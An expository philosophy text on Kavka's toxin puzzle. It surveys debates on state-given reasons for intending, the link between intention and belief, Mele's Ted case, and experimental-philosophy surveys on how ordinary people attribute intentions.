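Philosophers who defend state-given reasons for intending, which Randolph Clarke calls autonomous reasons, usually rely on more ordinary examples than the toxin. In one example that Rudy-Hiller reports, you decide between two options now so that you can stop thinking about the matter and get on with an important task. Peace of mind is a benefit of having decided, and it does not favour either option. Clarke thinks the toxin case is peculiar in ways that make it a poor test of whether such reasons exist. According to Rudy-Hiller, Clarke attributes the woman's trouble to her conviction that she will not even try to drink the toxin, which he thinks makes the intention irrational. So one can accept autonomous reasons without expecting her to win the prize.

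Thomas Pink gave another example in 1991. You might choose one intention over another because you are more likely to stick to it, and you don't want to intend one thing and end up doing another. Suppose a walker likes the coast path and the hill path equally but knows she would waver if she chose the hill. She can choose the coast for that reason, even though being less likely to waver doesn't make the coast path itself more attractive.

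Stewart Goetz replied to Pink in 1998. Rudy-Hiller places him among the philosophers who think that reasons for an intention must be reasons for the act, and who explain the toxin case by the woman's belief that she will have no reason to drink. A defender of Goetz could point out that the walker already has good reasons to take either path, and that firmness only breaks the tie. The same is true of someone who decides early for peace of mind. The woman has no such tie, and Pink's argument would not help her anyway, since an intention to drink the toxin is about as unstable as an intention can be. Schroeder cites Pink's later book, *The Psychology of Freedom*, as an example of work that compares a prize for intending with Pascal's kind of reason for belief.

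Schroeder's own argument starts from the fact that you must either do a thing or not do it, but you can put off intending either. He imagines deciding whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. The trip will be worth the traffic only if his brother is there, and his brother will phone this afternoon to tell him. The coming call is a reason not to have either intention yet, because if he decided now, he would do so without knowing whether his brother will be there. But the call is not a reason to drive or to stay at home, so it seems to be a state-given reason. It differs from a bribe because he finds it both easy and rational to respond to it by waiting.

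In a comparable case, Schroeder is offered $1,000 to remain undecided, until half an hour before giving a talk, about whether to give it clothed or naked. He could not remain undecided just for the money, and he thinks the only rational intention would be to wear clothes.

His other pair of cases concerns reasons to decide now. He is 80% confident that his brother will be in Los Angeles, which is not enough to justify the drive. His wife needs to know straight away who will have the car tomorrow. She does not mind what he decides, so her need is not a reason to drive or to stay, but it can still make it rational for him to form an intention now, without waiting for the phone call, to stay at home. Now suppose that his wife doesn't need to know, but someone offers him $1,000 to decide at once. The only rational decision would again be to stay, yet he would be 80% confident that the call would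 rationally require him to change his mind. He does not have this expectation when he decides for his wife's sake, because once she has made plans around his decision, he will have a reason to keep to it.

Schroeder accepts that the million is the wrong kind of reason to intend to drink, but he objects that philosophers took this one case and concluded that all state-given reasons are of the wrong kind. He suggests looking instead at what intentions are for, which is to close off deliberation so that we can plan and coordinate with other people. His wife benefits from his intention only because it closes off deliberation in this way. The woman would receive her million even if her intention did not, for example if she reopened the question at one minute past midnight. Schroeder offers this as an outline of an answer and admits that it needs refining.

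Hieronymi (2013), in *The Use of Reasons in Thought*, replies that such cases show less than Schroeder thinks. His wife's need does not bear on whether to drive, so he cannot settle that question on that basis. Her need is a reason to get the decision made, but he then has to make it on the usual grounds, such as the traffic and the chance of seeing his brother. As evidence for this distinction, Hieronymi points out that people often resolve to make up their minds about something and find that they can't.

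This is convincing about the car, and it leaves Hieronymi and Schroeder fairly little to disagree about in the toxin case. Both deny that the million is the right kind of reason to intend to drink, and both think it is hard to settle on something if you expect to have good reason to change your mind. Hieronymi says that without the wife's request, the driver should find his reasons insufficient to settle the matter for this very reason. But Schroeder has shown that calling the prize state-given is not a full explanation. A full explanation has to mention something else about the toxin, and the obvious candidate is that the woman sees no reason to drink it.

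### Intending what you see no reason to do

Kavka's explanation was that you cannot intend an act you have no reason to do, at least when you have substantial reasons not to do it. Rudy-Hiller considers a version without this qualification, on which you cannot intend an act if you believe you will have no justifying reason to do it. He rejects it because of an example from Mele.

Ted is under a curse that makes him drink any vial of toxin he comes across. He controls only whether he drinks it intentionally. He also always carries out his intentions unless he revokes them for a sufficient reason. If the billionaire makes Ted the offer, Ted can win. He will drink the toxin whatever he intends, so he has nothing to lose by intending to drink it and will have no reason to revoke the intention tomorrow. Yet he sees nothing that would justify drinking it.

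One might object that Ted can only predict that he will drink, since he is bound to do so. Mele replies that it is still up to Ted whether he drinks intentionally. Rudy-Hiller adds a more realistic example. Laura, who has Tourette syndrome, is stuck in a boring philosophy talk. She can tell she will start cursing within a minute, so she decides to curse now, perhaps to make the talk stop at a suitable point. She intends to do something she was going to do anyway.

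Ted's case refutes the unqualified principle, but it does not clearly refute Kavka's. The illness gives an ordinary person a reason not to drink, because she can avoid it by leaving the vial alone. It gives Ted no reason to avoid drinking intentionally, because he will be just as ill if he drinks unintentionally.

Rudy-Hiller replaces justifying reasons with motivating ones. A justifying reason shows that an act is in some way desirable or required, while a motivating reason explains what moved someone to do it. We can learn why a man committed a terrible crime without finding anything that justified it. Rudy-Hiller's principle is that you cannot intend an act if you believe you will have no motivating reason that could explain your doing it intentionally. You can meet this condition without having an explanation in mind, as long as you don't believe there will be none. So a weak-willed man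 can intend to have another drink he knows he shouldn't have, since his craving explains it.

According to Rudy-Hiller, the woman with the vial cannot identify what would motivate her to drink tomorrow, whereas Ted can explain his drinking by the fact that he formed the intention and has no reason to revoke it.

People also do things for no reason, and they can plan to do so. Someone might intend to walk home tomorrow on the left-hand side of the street without thinking he has a reason to choose that side. The unqualified principle about justifying reasons wrongly implies that this is impossible. Kavka's version allows it, because nothing counts against the left-hand side, and Rudy-Hiller's allows it as long as the walker's whim can explain what he does.

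The two versions come apart when there are reasons against the act. Suppose a man announces that he will swim in a freezing sea tomorrow, and his only motive for swimming is that he has decided to. Rudy-Hiller thinks that people can act out of sheer wilfulness like this. Kavka's version implies that the man cannot even intend to swim, unless keeping to his decision counts as a reason. Rudy-Hiller seems to be right about the swimmer. (*Toxic intentions* reports experiments suggesting that the ordinary concept of intention does not require any practical reason for the act.)

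But this causes trouble for his explanation of the toxin case. If a bare decision can be the swimmer's motive, it is unclear why the woman could not expect to drink the toxin just because she had decided to. Rudy-Hiller says ordinary people would have no motivation to drink. That is probably true, but it seems to reflect how stubborn most people are rather than the nature of intention. He could add that she, unlike Ted, will have a good reason to revoke her decision, but his explanation would then depend on the illness, as Kavka's does.

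### Why a reason against drinking matters so much

Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, thinks the usual explanations all miss the real problem. She rejects the views that state-given reasons are not real reasons for intending, that we can intend only what we see some reason to do, and that intending to do something requires believing that we will do it. She says we need to explain why we can't form an intention for a state-given reason when we have reasons against the act, even though we can intend to do things we have reasons against and, if there is a state-given reason, can also intend to do things we have no particular reason to do.

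| Intended act | Reason for the act | Reason against it | Prize for intending | Can you intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the dentist | Healthier teeth | Pain | None | Yes |
| Drink a glass of water tomorrow | None | None | $1,000,000 | Apparently |
| Drink the toxin tomorrow | None | Illness | $1,000,000 | Apparently not |

The size of the prize does not explain this pattern. The $1 million prize is a hundred times what the woman would pay to avoid the illness. If the toxin caused only a nasty taste that she would pay $1 to avoid, the prize would be a million times that amount, but by the afternoon she would still have a slight reason not to drink and no reason to drink.

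Hieronymi's distinction between making a decision and getting it made suggests a better answer. The prize gives you a reason to get yourself to decide to drink. You have no reason not to drink the water, so you can decide to drink it arbitrarily, as you would pick one of two identical tins in a shop. But with the toxin, you still have to settle whether to drink, and everything that bears on that question counts against drinking.

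This answer assumes that you can win the money when the drink is water, an example John Broome calls the non-toxin case. Hieronymi is not sure that she could. She grants that people can do harmless things on a whim, but she doubts that she can decide tonight to do something on a whim tomorrow, because by noon the slightest reason against drinking, or just a change of mood, would stop her. If she is right, the water differs from the toxin only in degree, and the pattern that Semerani wants to explain is less sharp than it looks.

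The wilful swimmer is harder to explain. He has strong reasons against swimming and only his own decision in favour, yet he seems able to intend to swim, while the woman who would gain a million dollars by intending to drink the toxin does not seem able to intend it. One difference is that he fully expects to swim tomorrow, whereas she is fairly sure that she won't drink the toxin when the afternoon comes.

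## Can you intend to do what you believe you will not do?

A woman who plans to take the million and then change her mind does not intend to drink the toxin. Suppose instead that at eleven o'clock she tells herself she will drink it, and she means to go through with it. But she knows herself fairly well and predicts that tomorrow afternoon she will look at the vial, think about the illness and leave it alone. Many philosophers think this prediction by itself would keep her from intending to drink. If they are right, her beliefs about what she will do might explain the puzzle without any theory of what counts as a reason to intend.

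### Three claims about intention and belief

Philosophers have tied intention to belief more or less tightly:

1. Intending to do something is a kind of belief that you will do it.
2. Intending to do something requires believing that you will do it, but there is more to the intention than this belief.
3. Intending to do something requires only that you do not believe you won't do it.

Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have defended the view that intention is a kind of belief. In his later work, Harman described an intention as a belief about what you are doing or will do that can guide and motivate you through practical thinking. Schwenkler, who has defended a similar view with Berislav Marušić, argues for it from the way we plan. If he intends to go to a conference in February, he books a hotel in that city, which would make no sense unless he believed he would be there. Likewise,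 a woman who intended to drink the toxin would cancel her plans for tomorrow evening, because she would expect to be ill.

Paul Grice argued in 1971 that intending to do something requires believing that you will do it, partly because it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". But he denied that this belief could be what moves you to act. If deciding were just adopting a belief about your future without evidence, he wrote, it would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". On his view, you first will the act, and then infer that you are going to do it from the state of your will and what you know about your abilities.

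Donald Davidson thought that even this condition is too strong. In his example, a man tries to make ten carbon copies at once as he writes, without knowing whether he is pressing hard enough. If all ten come out, he has made ten copies intentionally, although he did not believe at the time that he was doing so. If he had intended only to try, he would have done everything he intended even if the bottom five copies were blank, which seems wrong. Davidson kept a weaker condition, that you cannot intend to do something you believe is impossible.

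Michael Bratman has a similar example about the future. A man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that he is absent-minded and may cycle straight past it. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, suggests that such people partly believe they will act, and so may have only a partial intention. Setiya weakened his condition because of cases like these. In a passage that Sinhababu (2013) quotes in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Setiya says that someone who is doing something intentionally either believes he is doing it or is at least more confident that he is than he would otherwise be.

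Bratman and Mele require only that you not believe you won't do what you intend. Bratman treats this mainly as a demand of rationality, so it is irrational to intend to do what you believe you will not do. Mele proposes it as a condition on intending at all. He first suggests that you cannot intend to do something you believe you will not, or probably will not, do. His final explanation of the toxin case needs only a weaker principle, that you cannot intend to do something if you are convinced that you won't even try. That would be enough to rule out the woman with the vial intending to drink, since drinking is easy and she would fail to do it only by not trying.

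A few philosophers reject even the modest versions. Anscombe says that a man could be as certain as possible that he will break under torture and still be determined not to break. Rudy-Hiller cites her and Holton as allowing that people can intend what they fully believe they won't do. He leaves open whether people can intend what they believe they won't even try to do.

### The argument from self-prediction

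Here is how the toxin argument goes if it relies on belief, again in the voice of the person who has received the offer:

1. I am rational, and I expect to be just as rational tomorrow afternoon.
2. Tomorrow afternoon I will see no point in drinking the toxin and a good reason not to.
3. A rational person in that position does not drink.
4. So I believe that I will not drink.
5. I cannot intend to drink while I believe that I will not.
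6. So I cannot intend to drink.

Mele's first proposal is line 5 almost word for word. On Bratman's view, the line should say that I cannot *rationally* intend to drink, and the conclusion should change to match. Velleman and Grice say that intending to drink involves believing that I will. To get to line 5, they must add that I can't clear-headedly believe this while also believing that I won't. But they need less from the rest of the argument, because the woman would lack the belief they require even if she had no idea what she was going to do.

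| View | What she must believe at midnight | What is enough to stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Intention is a kind of belief (Harman, Velleman) | That she will drink | Doubt about whether she will |
| Intention requires belief (Grice) | That she will drink | Doubt about whether she will |
| Intention requires no contrary belief (Bratman, Mele) | Nothing | Believing that she will not |

Setiya's weakened condition does not support the argument by itself. Suppose the woman would be 10% confident that she would drink if she had the intention, and 1% confident if she did not. Her greater confidence would satisfy the condition, but she would still think it 90% likely that she would leave the vial alone.

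### Does the argument go in a circle?

Line 4 is a prediction about whether she will drink. That depends partly on whether she forms the intention, which is what the argument is supposed to settle. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that she would drink if she had the intention at midnight, and a 1% chance if she did not. Then either assumption about whether she will form the intention supports itself. If she assumes that she won't form it, she should expect not to drink, and line 5 then implies that she cannot form it. If she assumes that she will form it, she should expect to drink, and line 5 does not rule that out.

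She can break the circle only if she predicts that she probably wouldn't drink the toxin even if she intended to. If the chance of drinking with the intention is 30% instead of 90%, she should expect not to drink whichever assumption she starts from. That is enough for a principle about what you believe you probably won't do, but Mele's explanation needs a chance close to zero, because his principle about trying requires her to be convinced that she won't even try.

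The figure depends on how likely she is to carry out an intention that can no longer benefit her. Line 3 is the claim that a rational person would not carry it out, which Gauthier denies.

Line 4 may also express an intention rather than a prediction, as "I am going to fail this exam" sometimes does. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predictions, which are based on evidence, from decisions, which are based on reasons for acting. She grants that the two are hard to keep apart when you predict your own act by considering which reasons you will find convincing, since you are then likely to end up making the decision.

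The woman with the vial asks herself whether she will drink, looks for a reason to, finds none, and concludes that she won't. By then she has probably decided not to drink. If so, her belief that she won't drink comes from an intention not to, so it is not surprising that she cannot also intend to drink.

### Velleman on beliefs that make themselves true

If intending to drink were believing that she will drink, and this belief would make her drink, then the belief would be true if she adopted it, so perhaps she is free to adopt it. Velleman built a theory of intention on beliefs of this kind. He defines an intention as an expectation that makes itself true, that you have because you want it to come true, and that you recognise as having both these features. Someone ordering lunch can say she will have the soup or the salad and be right either way, because she will have whatever she says.

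Velleman thinks this explains much of our sense of freedom. As Holton explains in *Free Will XV*, Velleman calls the future epistemically open if we could correctly describe it in more than one way, which may be so even if the laws of nature allow only one outcome. According to *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in contemporary epistemology*, he holds that we have an "epistemic license" to adopt a belief that will make itself true, and that practical reasons, such as wanting money, can decide between two such beliefs when the evidence is neutral.

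The woman wants money, but Velleman's definition seems to rule out her collecting the million by expecting to drink and turning out to be right, because her expectation would not come from a desire for its fulfilment. Holton illustrates this part of the definition with an insomniac who believes that he won't fall asleep and knows that this belief is keeping him awake. His belief is self-fulfilling, but he does not intend to stay awake, because he doesn't want to. If the woman somehow convinced herself that she would drink, she would be in much the same state, because she does not want the belief to come true, even though she wants to have it.

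It is also doubtful that the belief would make itself true. On Velleman's theory, our expectations influence us because we want to know what we are doing, and he explains in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* that we achieve this mainly by knowing what we are just about to do. By the afternoon, then, last night's expectation will have little influence on her. She can expect instead that she is about to pour the toxin down the sink, pour it away, and still know what she is doing. If she wanted very badly to fulfil last night's expectation, she would drink, but then she would resemble the person who takes pride in keeping promises to herself, whom Kavka excluded.

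Rae Langton has raised a more general worry about self-fulfilling beliefs. In her example, a box contains a card that has whatever colour you believe it to have. You would be right whichever colour you settled on, but it isn't clear that you could settle on one, or that you should. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, explains the difficulty: if you will be right whatever you believe, that gives you no reason to believe a thing rather than disbelieve it.

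Antill's solution is that we should believe whatever would be best if it were true. For example, a hungry child whose parents will feed her if she expects to be fed should expect to be fed. He distinguishes this from believing something because the belief itself is useful, which he thinks we cannot and should not do. Suppose a billionaire offers you a million dollars for believing that you are going to be a millionaire. Antill's rule supports this belief because being a millionaire would be good. Kavka's billionaire pays the same amount for an intention to drink, but drinking itself is worth −$10,000 and not drinking is worth nothing. Under Antill's rule, the woman should therefore believe that she won't drink, even if believing that she will would also make itself true.

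### Mele's Ted

Mele (1992) tries to describe someone who can win the money. He requires the winner to be convinced at midnight that they will have no reason to drink. This excludes, for example, people heroically committed to carrying out whatever they intend, since that commitment would give them a reason to drink. If anyone can win under this condition, not every intention is based on a reason for the intended act.

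His winner is Ted, the man who is bound to drink any non-fatal liquid toxin near him because an evil genius is determined that he will. At first Ted mistook the toxins for water or iced tea. When he became more careful, he started drinking them in his sleep. Neither Ted nor the genius cares how it happens, and the genius won't interfere if he knows that Ted will drink the toxin intentionally. With the usual figures, Ted gains $990,000 from the offer if he forms the intention and loses $10,000 if he does not. He can't get the outcomes that tempt everybody else, in which he stays well.

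Ted nearly misses out on the money because of a principle he remembers from studying philosophy. Davidson and Alvin Goldman held that people do something intentionally only if they do it for a reason. Ted will have no reason to drink the toxin, so it seems that he will not drink it intentionally, whatever he decides tonight. He doubts that he can intend to drink it while he is convinced of that.

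He solves this problem by remembering that he never abandons an intention without a reason, and that he will have no reason to abandon this one. He can therefore expect to still have the intention at noon and to drink the toxin because of it, just as he does other easy things he intends to do. He decides to stir the toxin into a milkshake at 12:01 and goes to bed confident that he will be rich when he wakes up.

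If this story is coherent, Ted drinks the toxin intentionally but not for a reason, and the principle he learned is false. Mele denies that Ted's intention is itself his reason, and gives the example of switching on his own computer. He could say he did it "because I intended to", which would rule out an accident, but his reason was that he wanted to show his daughter how the computer worked. Rudy-Hiller counts the intention as Ted's motive, and so disagrees with Mele about whether Ted acts for a reason of any kind, but not about whether Ted can win.

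Mele also has to explain how the prize can produce the intention, since it is not a reason to drink. He compares Ted to someone who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good options. The coin gives no reason to prefer either option, but it can still lead the person to pick one. Drinking intentionally and drinking unintentionally are equally bad for Ted, so he can let the million dollars lead him to pick drinking intentionally. An ordinary person cannot do this, because leaving the vial alone is better than drinking it either way.

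By the afternoon, Ted has the money and no longer has a reason to intend to drink. Mele thinks that the intention is neither rational nor irrational at that point, and that Ted is stuck with it. He argues that it would be irrational only if Ted had a reason to give it up, and that such a reason would have to come from a reason not to drink. But Ted cannot avoid drinking. Someone who knows that he can't swim has, in one sense, no reason to swim the English Channel even for a million-dollar prize, because he would fail if he tried. In the same sense, Ted has no reason not to drink.

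Ted's case is very strange, and Mele does not think it overturns the traditional account of action. Mele holds that people can do what they intend without a reason only when they are convinced that they will do it whatever they intend. But he credits Kavka with noticing that such a person might not be so far-fetched in nuclear deterrence, the setting that gave rise to the puzzle. A president might believe that her country would retaliate after a nuclear attack whatever she ordered, because the surviving generals would ignore her. If announcing a sincere intention to retaliate would help prevent the attack, she could form that intention as easily as Ted forms his.

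### What the missing belief explains

Mele concludes from Ted's case that what immediately prevents the rest of us from intending to drink is our conviction that we won't even try. We are convinced of this because we are convinced that we will have no reason to drink. Rudy-Hiller objects that this explanation is incomplete, since we expect not to try only because we can see nothing that would move us to drink.

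Rudy-Hiller may be right about where the belief comes from, but a belief can still prevent an intention even if something else explains the belief. One of his own examples suggests this. Myrna is an academic who checked her email every five minutes and could not form reliable intentions to meet her deadlines. Then she installed an application that locked her out of her email for hours at a time, and the problem disappeared. She presumably had good reasons to meet the deadlines all along, but the application changed what she could expect of herself.

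We can compare the woman with the vial to people who have reasons to act but don't expect to, or who expect to act but have no reason to. For example, Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, has strong reasons to write a review but predicts that he never will.

| Person and act | Sees a reason to do it? | Expects to try? | Can intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient, going to the dentist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
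| Anscombe's prisoner, holding out under torture | Yes | Yes, but expects to fail | Apparently |
| Procrastinate, writing the review | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Ted, drinking the toxin | No | Yes | Yes, according to Mele |
| The woman, drinking the toxin | No | No | Apparently not |

The prisoner's case counts against the principle that you cannot intend what you believe you will fail to do, but not against Mele's principle about trying. Procrastinate's case supports Mele, at least if he is convinced that he will never open the file. He can tell himself that he will write the review, but this sounds more like a wish than an intention. Ted's case shows that someone can have an intention without seeing a reason for the act. But he is an imperfect comparison for the woman because, unlike her, he expects to drink and has nothing to gain by not drinking intentionally.

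To separate these, suppose an old friend who has never been wrong about the woman tells her that she will drink the toxin, because she always goes through with stupid dares. She believes him. Unlike Ted, she still thinks she could leave the vial alone and stay well. She now expects to drink, so Mele's principle no longer rules out her intending to, but she does not seem to intend it. She is more likely to treat the prediction as a warning and ask her daughter to hide the vial. Hieronymi discusses people who plan around their own bad decisions, such as a parent who thinks it best to let a child cry, knows that he will give in, and leaves his partner in charge. Hieronymi says that predicting a decision is not the same as making it. So although expecting not to drink may prevent the woman from intending to drink, losing that expectation would not be enough to win her the money.

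The explanation also relies heavily on the disputed claim that drinking would be irrational. The woman expects not to drink because she thinks that drinking would be irrational and that she will be rational. Someone who shares Gauthier's view that drinking would be rational can use the same reasoning to predict that they will drink. Levy and Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, both criticise Gauthier's view, but they need other arguments to do so, because line 3 of the argument from self-prediction already assumes that he is wrong.

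However, a prediction can rest on experience instead of a theory of rationality. Suppose a convinced follower of Gauthier has never managed to swallow even a spoonful of cough medicine. She thinks it would be rational to drink the toxin, but she is certain she won't even pick up the vial. If Mele is right, she can't intend to drink it either.

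## What do non-philosophers say about such intentions?

Arguments about the toxin puzzle often rely on which sentences sound right. If "she intends to drink it, though she sees no reason to" sounds wrong, a philosopher may conclude that intentions require reasons. But a philosopher's theory may bias their sense of what sounds right. In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2021) quote Mele's 2001 suggestion that accounts of intentional action should fit what most non-specialists would say about particular cases. Several researchers have now put such cases to the public.

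### Intending to drink for no good reason

In *Toxic intentions*, Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri report three experiments based on the toxin puzzle. They tested the reasons constraint, the claim that you cannot voluntarily intend to do something you have no practical reason to do. Many philosophers think the puzzle supports this constraint and so refutes "pure voluntarism", the view that we have the same voluntary control over our intentions as over our decisions.

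Participants judged a character who said he chose to intend to do something, such as drink a toxic chemical. Buckwalter and colleagues report that participants denied he had a good reason to do it, but still judged that he voluntarily intended to. If the everyday concept of intention included the reasons constraint, people who saw no good reason to drink should have refused to say that he intended to, just as they would refuse to call a man a bachelor if they knew he was married. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that the concept does not include the constraint, and that people consider intentions as voluntary as decisions.

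The comparison with decisions would be trivial if deciding to do something were the same as forming an intention to do it, as Clarke and many others think. *Deciding Without Intending* discusses evidence against this view, including a case in which a significant number of English speakers credit someone with a decision but not with the matching intention. If someone can decide to do something without intending to do it, then the finding that people consider decisions and intentions equally voluntary is informative. But one could then accept that the woman with the vial has decided to drink and still deny that she intends to, and the billionaire pays only for the intention.

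The finding is also consistent with Rudy-Hiller's explanation, which requires only that you not rule out having some motive. Participants denied that the character had a *good* reason to drink, but they may still have assumed that something moved him, such as bravado.

### Intending what you think is impossible

Buckwalter and colleagues tested whether people think you can intend to do something you believe you cannot do. In one story, enemy forces are about to torture a captured military operative called Arnold. He believes brain chemistry makes it completely impossible to withstand this kind of torture. He thinks of his oath to his country and says, "It's impossible but I will withstand the torture." The other stories involve a lifeguard trying to revive a drowned swimmer, a heroin addict resisting his cravings, a physicist working on a proof, and a man whose broken-down car is blocking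 in an angry neighbour.

Each of the 540 participants read one story, about a character who believed either that success was possible or that it was impossible. They then rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Average agreement that the character intended to succeed was 6.32 when the character thought success was possible and 5.25, still well above the midpoint of 4, when the character thought it was impossible. In the impossible versions, participants also tended to agree that the character had decided to do it (5.44) and that it was up to the character whether to intend it (5.28).

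Participants might only have been adopting the character's own view of the situation. To test this, a second experiment gave 290 people the story of the physicist, Sabrina, and a choice of two answers. Some said whether or not she intends to solve the proof. Others said whether she actually intends to or "is only telling herself she intends". A third experiment, with 140 people, used the second pair of answers but added that Sabrina cancels all her other work and devotes all her time and resources to the proof.

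| Alternative to saying that she intends to solve it | She thinks it is impossible | She thinks it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| She does not intend to | 94% | 100% |
| She is only telling herself she intends to | 46% | 92% |
| The same, but she cancels all her other work | 82% | 96% |

*The percentages show how many people said that Sabrina intends to solve the proof.*

Buckwalter and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop to 46%. Perhaps people think such an intention is impossible, and had only been going along with Sabrina's description of herself. Or perhaps they think it is possible but irrational, and charitably declined to attribute it to her without better evidence. When participants had better evidence in the third experiment, most attributed the intention to her, which the researchers take to support the second explanation.

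These results count against the claim that intending to do something requires believing that you will succeed. But Arnold and Sabrina, like Anscombe's prisoner, expect to fail and are going to try anyway, so their stories do not test Mele's principle that you cannot intend what you are convinced you won't try to do. The third experiment gives that principle some indirect support, since evidence that Sabrina was trying hard persuaded people that she had the intention. Sabrina's prize is also for solving the proof, so it gives her a reason to do what she intends, which the million dollars does not.

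The 46% figure is a reason to read the toxin results cautiously. People may take a character's word that he intends to drink unless they have an easy way to say that he is fooling himself. "Only telling herself" would be an obvious description of a woman who muttered at midnight that she was going to drink the toxin.

### What people think reasoning allows

A different set of experiments suggests that people do see limits on what others can make themselves think and want. In *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* (2024), Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues argue that most people share an informal theory of how reasoning works. On this theory, you can choose whether to start reasoning but not the result, which will be whatever belief, desire or intention your reasons support. You can avoid that result only by not thinking or by interfering with what you think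 about, for instance by forgetting something.

Their first two studies come close to Kavka's puzzle, although they concern beliefs and desires rather than intentions. In one story, a ship's captain believes he is about to be caught in a storm. The belief makes him anxious, so he wishes he didn't have it. In another version, he wants to turn back but wishes he wanted to sail on, like the brave captains he admires. In both versions he has a state-given reason, since he would benefit from having a different state of mind. Some participants then read that he learns something that supports the belief or desire he wishes he had, such as a reliable forecast of clear weather or a large bonus for sailing through the storm. Others read that the forecast was unreliable or that there would be no bonus.

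Participants rated how easily the character could acquire the new state of mind by thinking, from 1 (extremely difficult) to 7 (extremely easy). Across four stories about beliefs, with 570 participants, the average was 4.25 when the character had good evidence for the new belief and 3.40 when the evidence was weak. Across four stories about desires, with 545 participants, the average was 4.51 when the character learned that the desired thing would be good for them and 3.54 otherwise. For the captain who wished he wanted to sail into the storm but had no bonus to gain, the average was 2.40. So people didn't think wishing for a desire was enough for him to reason his way to it. Hieronymi would predict this, since the captain's wish to be braver has no bearing on whether sailing into the storm is a good idea.

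In the third and fourth studies, 721 and 726 participants judged whether characters under pressure could hold a sensible or a foolish belief or desire. If the character stopped to think, average agreement was 5.55 for sensible beliefs and 2.93 for foolish ones, and the results for desires were similar. Participants thought that refusing to think could help a character keep a foolish belief (5.22), but would do little to help one who wanted to replace a sensible belief with a foolish one (3.00).

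The last two studies were about intentions. Participants read about a woman facing an armed mugger, a woman with a terrible job in a town with high unemployment, a poor parent whose daughter needs medicine, or the captain. They rated whether the character "has the ability to" form a sensible intention, such as to return to port, and a foolish one, such as to sail into the storm. The fifth study, with 580 participants, varied whether the character's belief about the situation was sensible, and the sixth, with 569, varied whether the character's desire was sensible.

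| What the character starts with | Able to form the sensible intention | Able to form the foolish intention |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible belief | 6.22 | 4.64 |
| Foolish belief | 5.61 | 5.48 |
| Sensible desire | 6.29 | 4.63 |
| Foolish desire | 5.96 | 5.83 |

This fits the theory fairly well. A captain who thinks his ship can survive anything can act on that belief or think again and turn back. A captain who knows his ship is falling apart has no such foolish belief to reason from, and people think he would find it harder to intend to sail on.

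But 4.64 is still above the midpoint, so on average people leaned towards saying that he *could* intend it. Participants also disagreed widely. When the character's belief was sensible, the most common answer, from 31% of participants, was to agree completely that the character could intend or act foolishly, and the next most common, from 15%, was to disagree completely. Cusimano and colleagues estimate that about a third of participants deny that such situations constrain anyone, perhaps because they think free will lets people choose anything. They think the rest consider a sensible character almost incapable of the foolish intention. This division looks too neat, because more than half of the participants answered between the two extremes. A safer conclusion is that many people think foolish intentions are harder to form, and only a minority think they are impossible.

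An earlier experiment bears on Kavka's ban on forgetting. In *Reason-Based Constraint in Theory of Mind*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2021) asked 939 participants how easily characters could come to want something bad, either by thinking about it or by taking a pill that made them forget how bad it would be. The captain, for example, would forget the condition of his ship. As the researchers predicted, the pill's ratings improved relative to those for thinking when the outcome would be very bad, but even then participants rated thinking as slightly easier (3.86, against 3.52 for the pill). This is strange if the reasons against wanting the outcome are the main obstacle, since the pill is supposed to remove them.

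### Do the two sets of results conflict?

These findings conflict less than the researchers' conclusions suggest, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Buckwalter and colleagues described characters who had already declared what they would do, and asked whether they intended to do it. Cusimano and colleagues asked what a character was able to intend before the character had decided anything. The same person can easily answer these questions differently. If a cautious friend announces that she will sell her house and bet the money on a horse, you may believe she intends to, even though yesterday you would have said she was incapable of intending it.

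People who regard intentions as no less voluntary than decisions may still regard them as constrained, since they might think decisions are constrained too. The studies by Cusimano and colleagues offer some support for this, although the researchers asked about actions rather than decisions. When the character's belief was sensible, participants rated the ability to form the foolish intention at 4.64 on average and the ability to carry it out at 4.36. The figures in the study of desires were 4.63 and 4.26. So participants did not think intending was harder than acting.

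These ratings need not count against Kavka, who thought that the woman with the vial could easily drink the toxin but could not intend to. Nobody has offered the captain a prize for the intention alone, so he has the same reasons against intending to sail into the storm as he has against doing it. Kavka expected reasons for intending to differ from reasons for acting only in unusual cases like the toxin offer, and neither of these studies of intention included one.

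Buckwalter and Turri's results do not require that people think you can *reason* your way from a prize to an intention. Participants could accept that a man intends to drink a toxic chemical without supposing that he formed the intention by weighing his reasons. There would be a real disagreement if Buckwalter and Turri claimed that people think such reasoning is possible. Rudy-Hiller describes the constraints that philosophers look for in the toxin case as limits on forming intentions through deliberation, and Cusimano and colleagues find that people also see limits on forming intentions this way.

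This might suggest that the woman could also win the money by refusing to think about the main facts, since the agreement only forbids her to forget them. Refusing to think might help her keep an intention to drink if she already had one. But she starts out planning not to drink, so she is like someone who has a sensible belief and wants a foolish one, and participants doubted that refusing to think would help such a person much.

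### From the word "intend" to a real offer

The experiments are most directly evidence about what people mean by "intend". Some philosophers think the concept of intention itself rules out intending to do what you see no reason to do. The toxin results are evidence against this view, but they are not conclusive, because a theory of action may need a stricter concept than the everyday one.

The survey results are much weaker evidence about what someone facing the billionaire could do. The billionaire's scanner detects a state of mind, so it would not help the woman if everyone she knew said that she intended to drink. Kavka also allowed that forming the intention might be extremely difficult rather than impossible, and a survey about the word "intend" cannot show how difficult it is. Buckwalter and colleagues say that even if it is possible to intend what you believe is impossible, we may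 not often be able to do so, and they leave open whether such intentions are rational. Cusimano and colleagues suspect that people's theory of reasoning comes partly from observing their own reasoning, which would make it some evidence of how minds work. But they call this speculative, and they recruited only people living in the United States.

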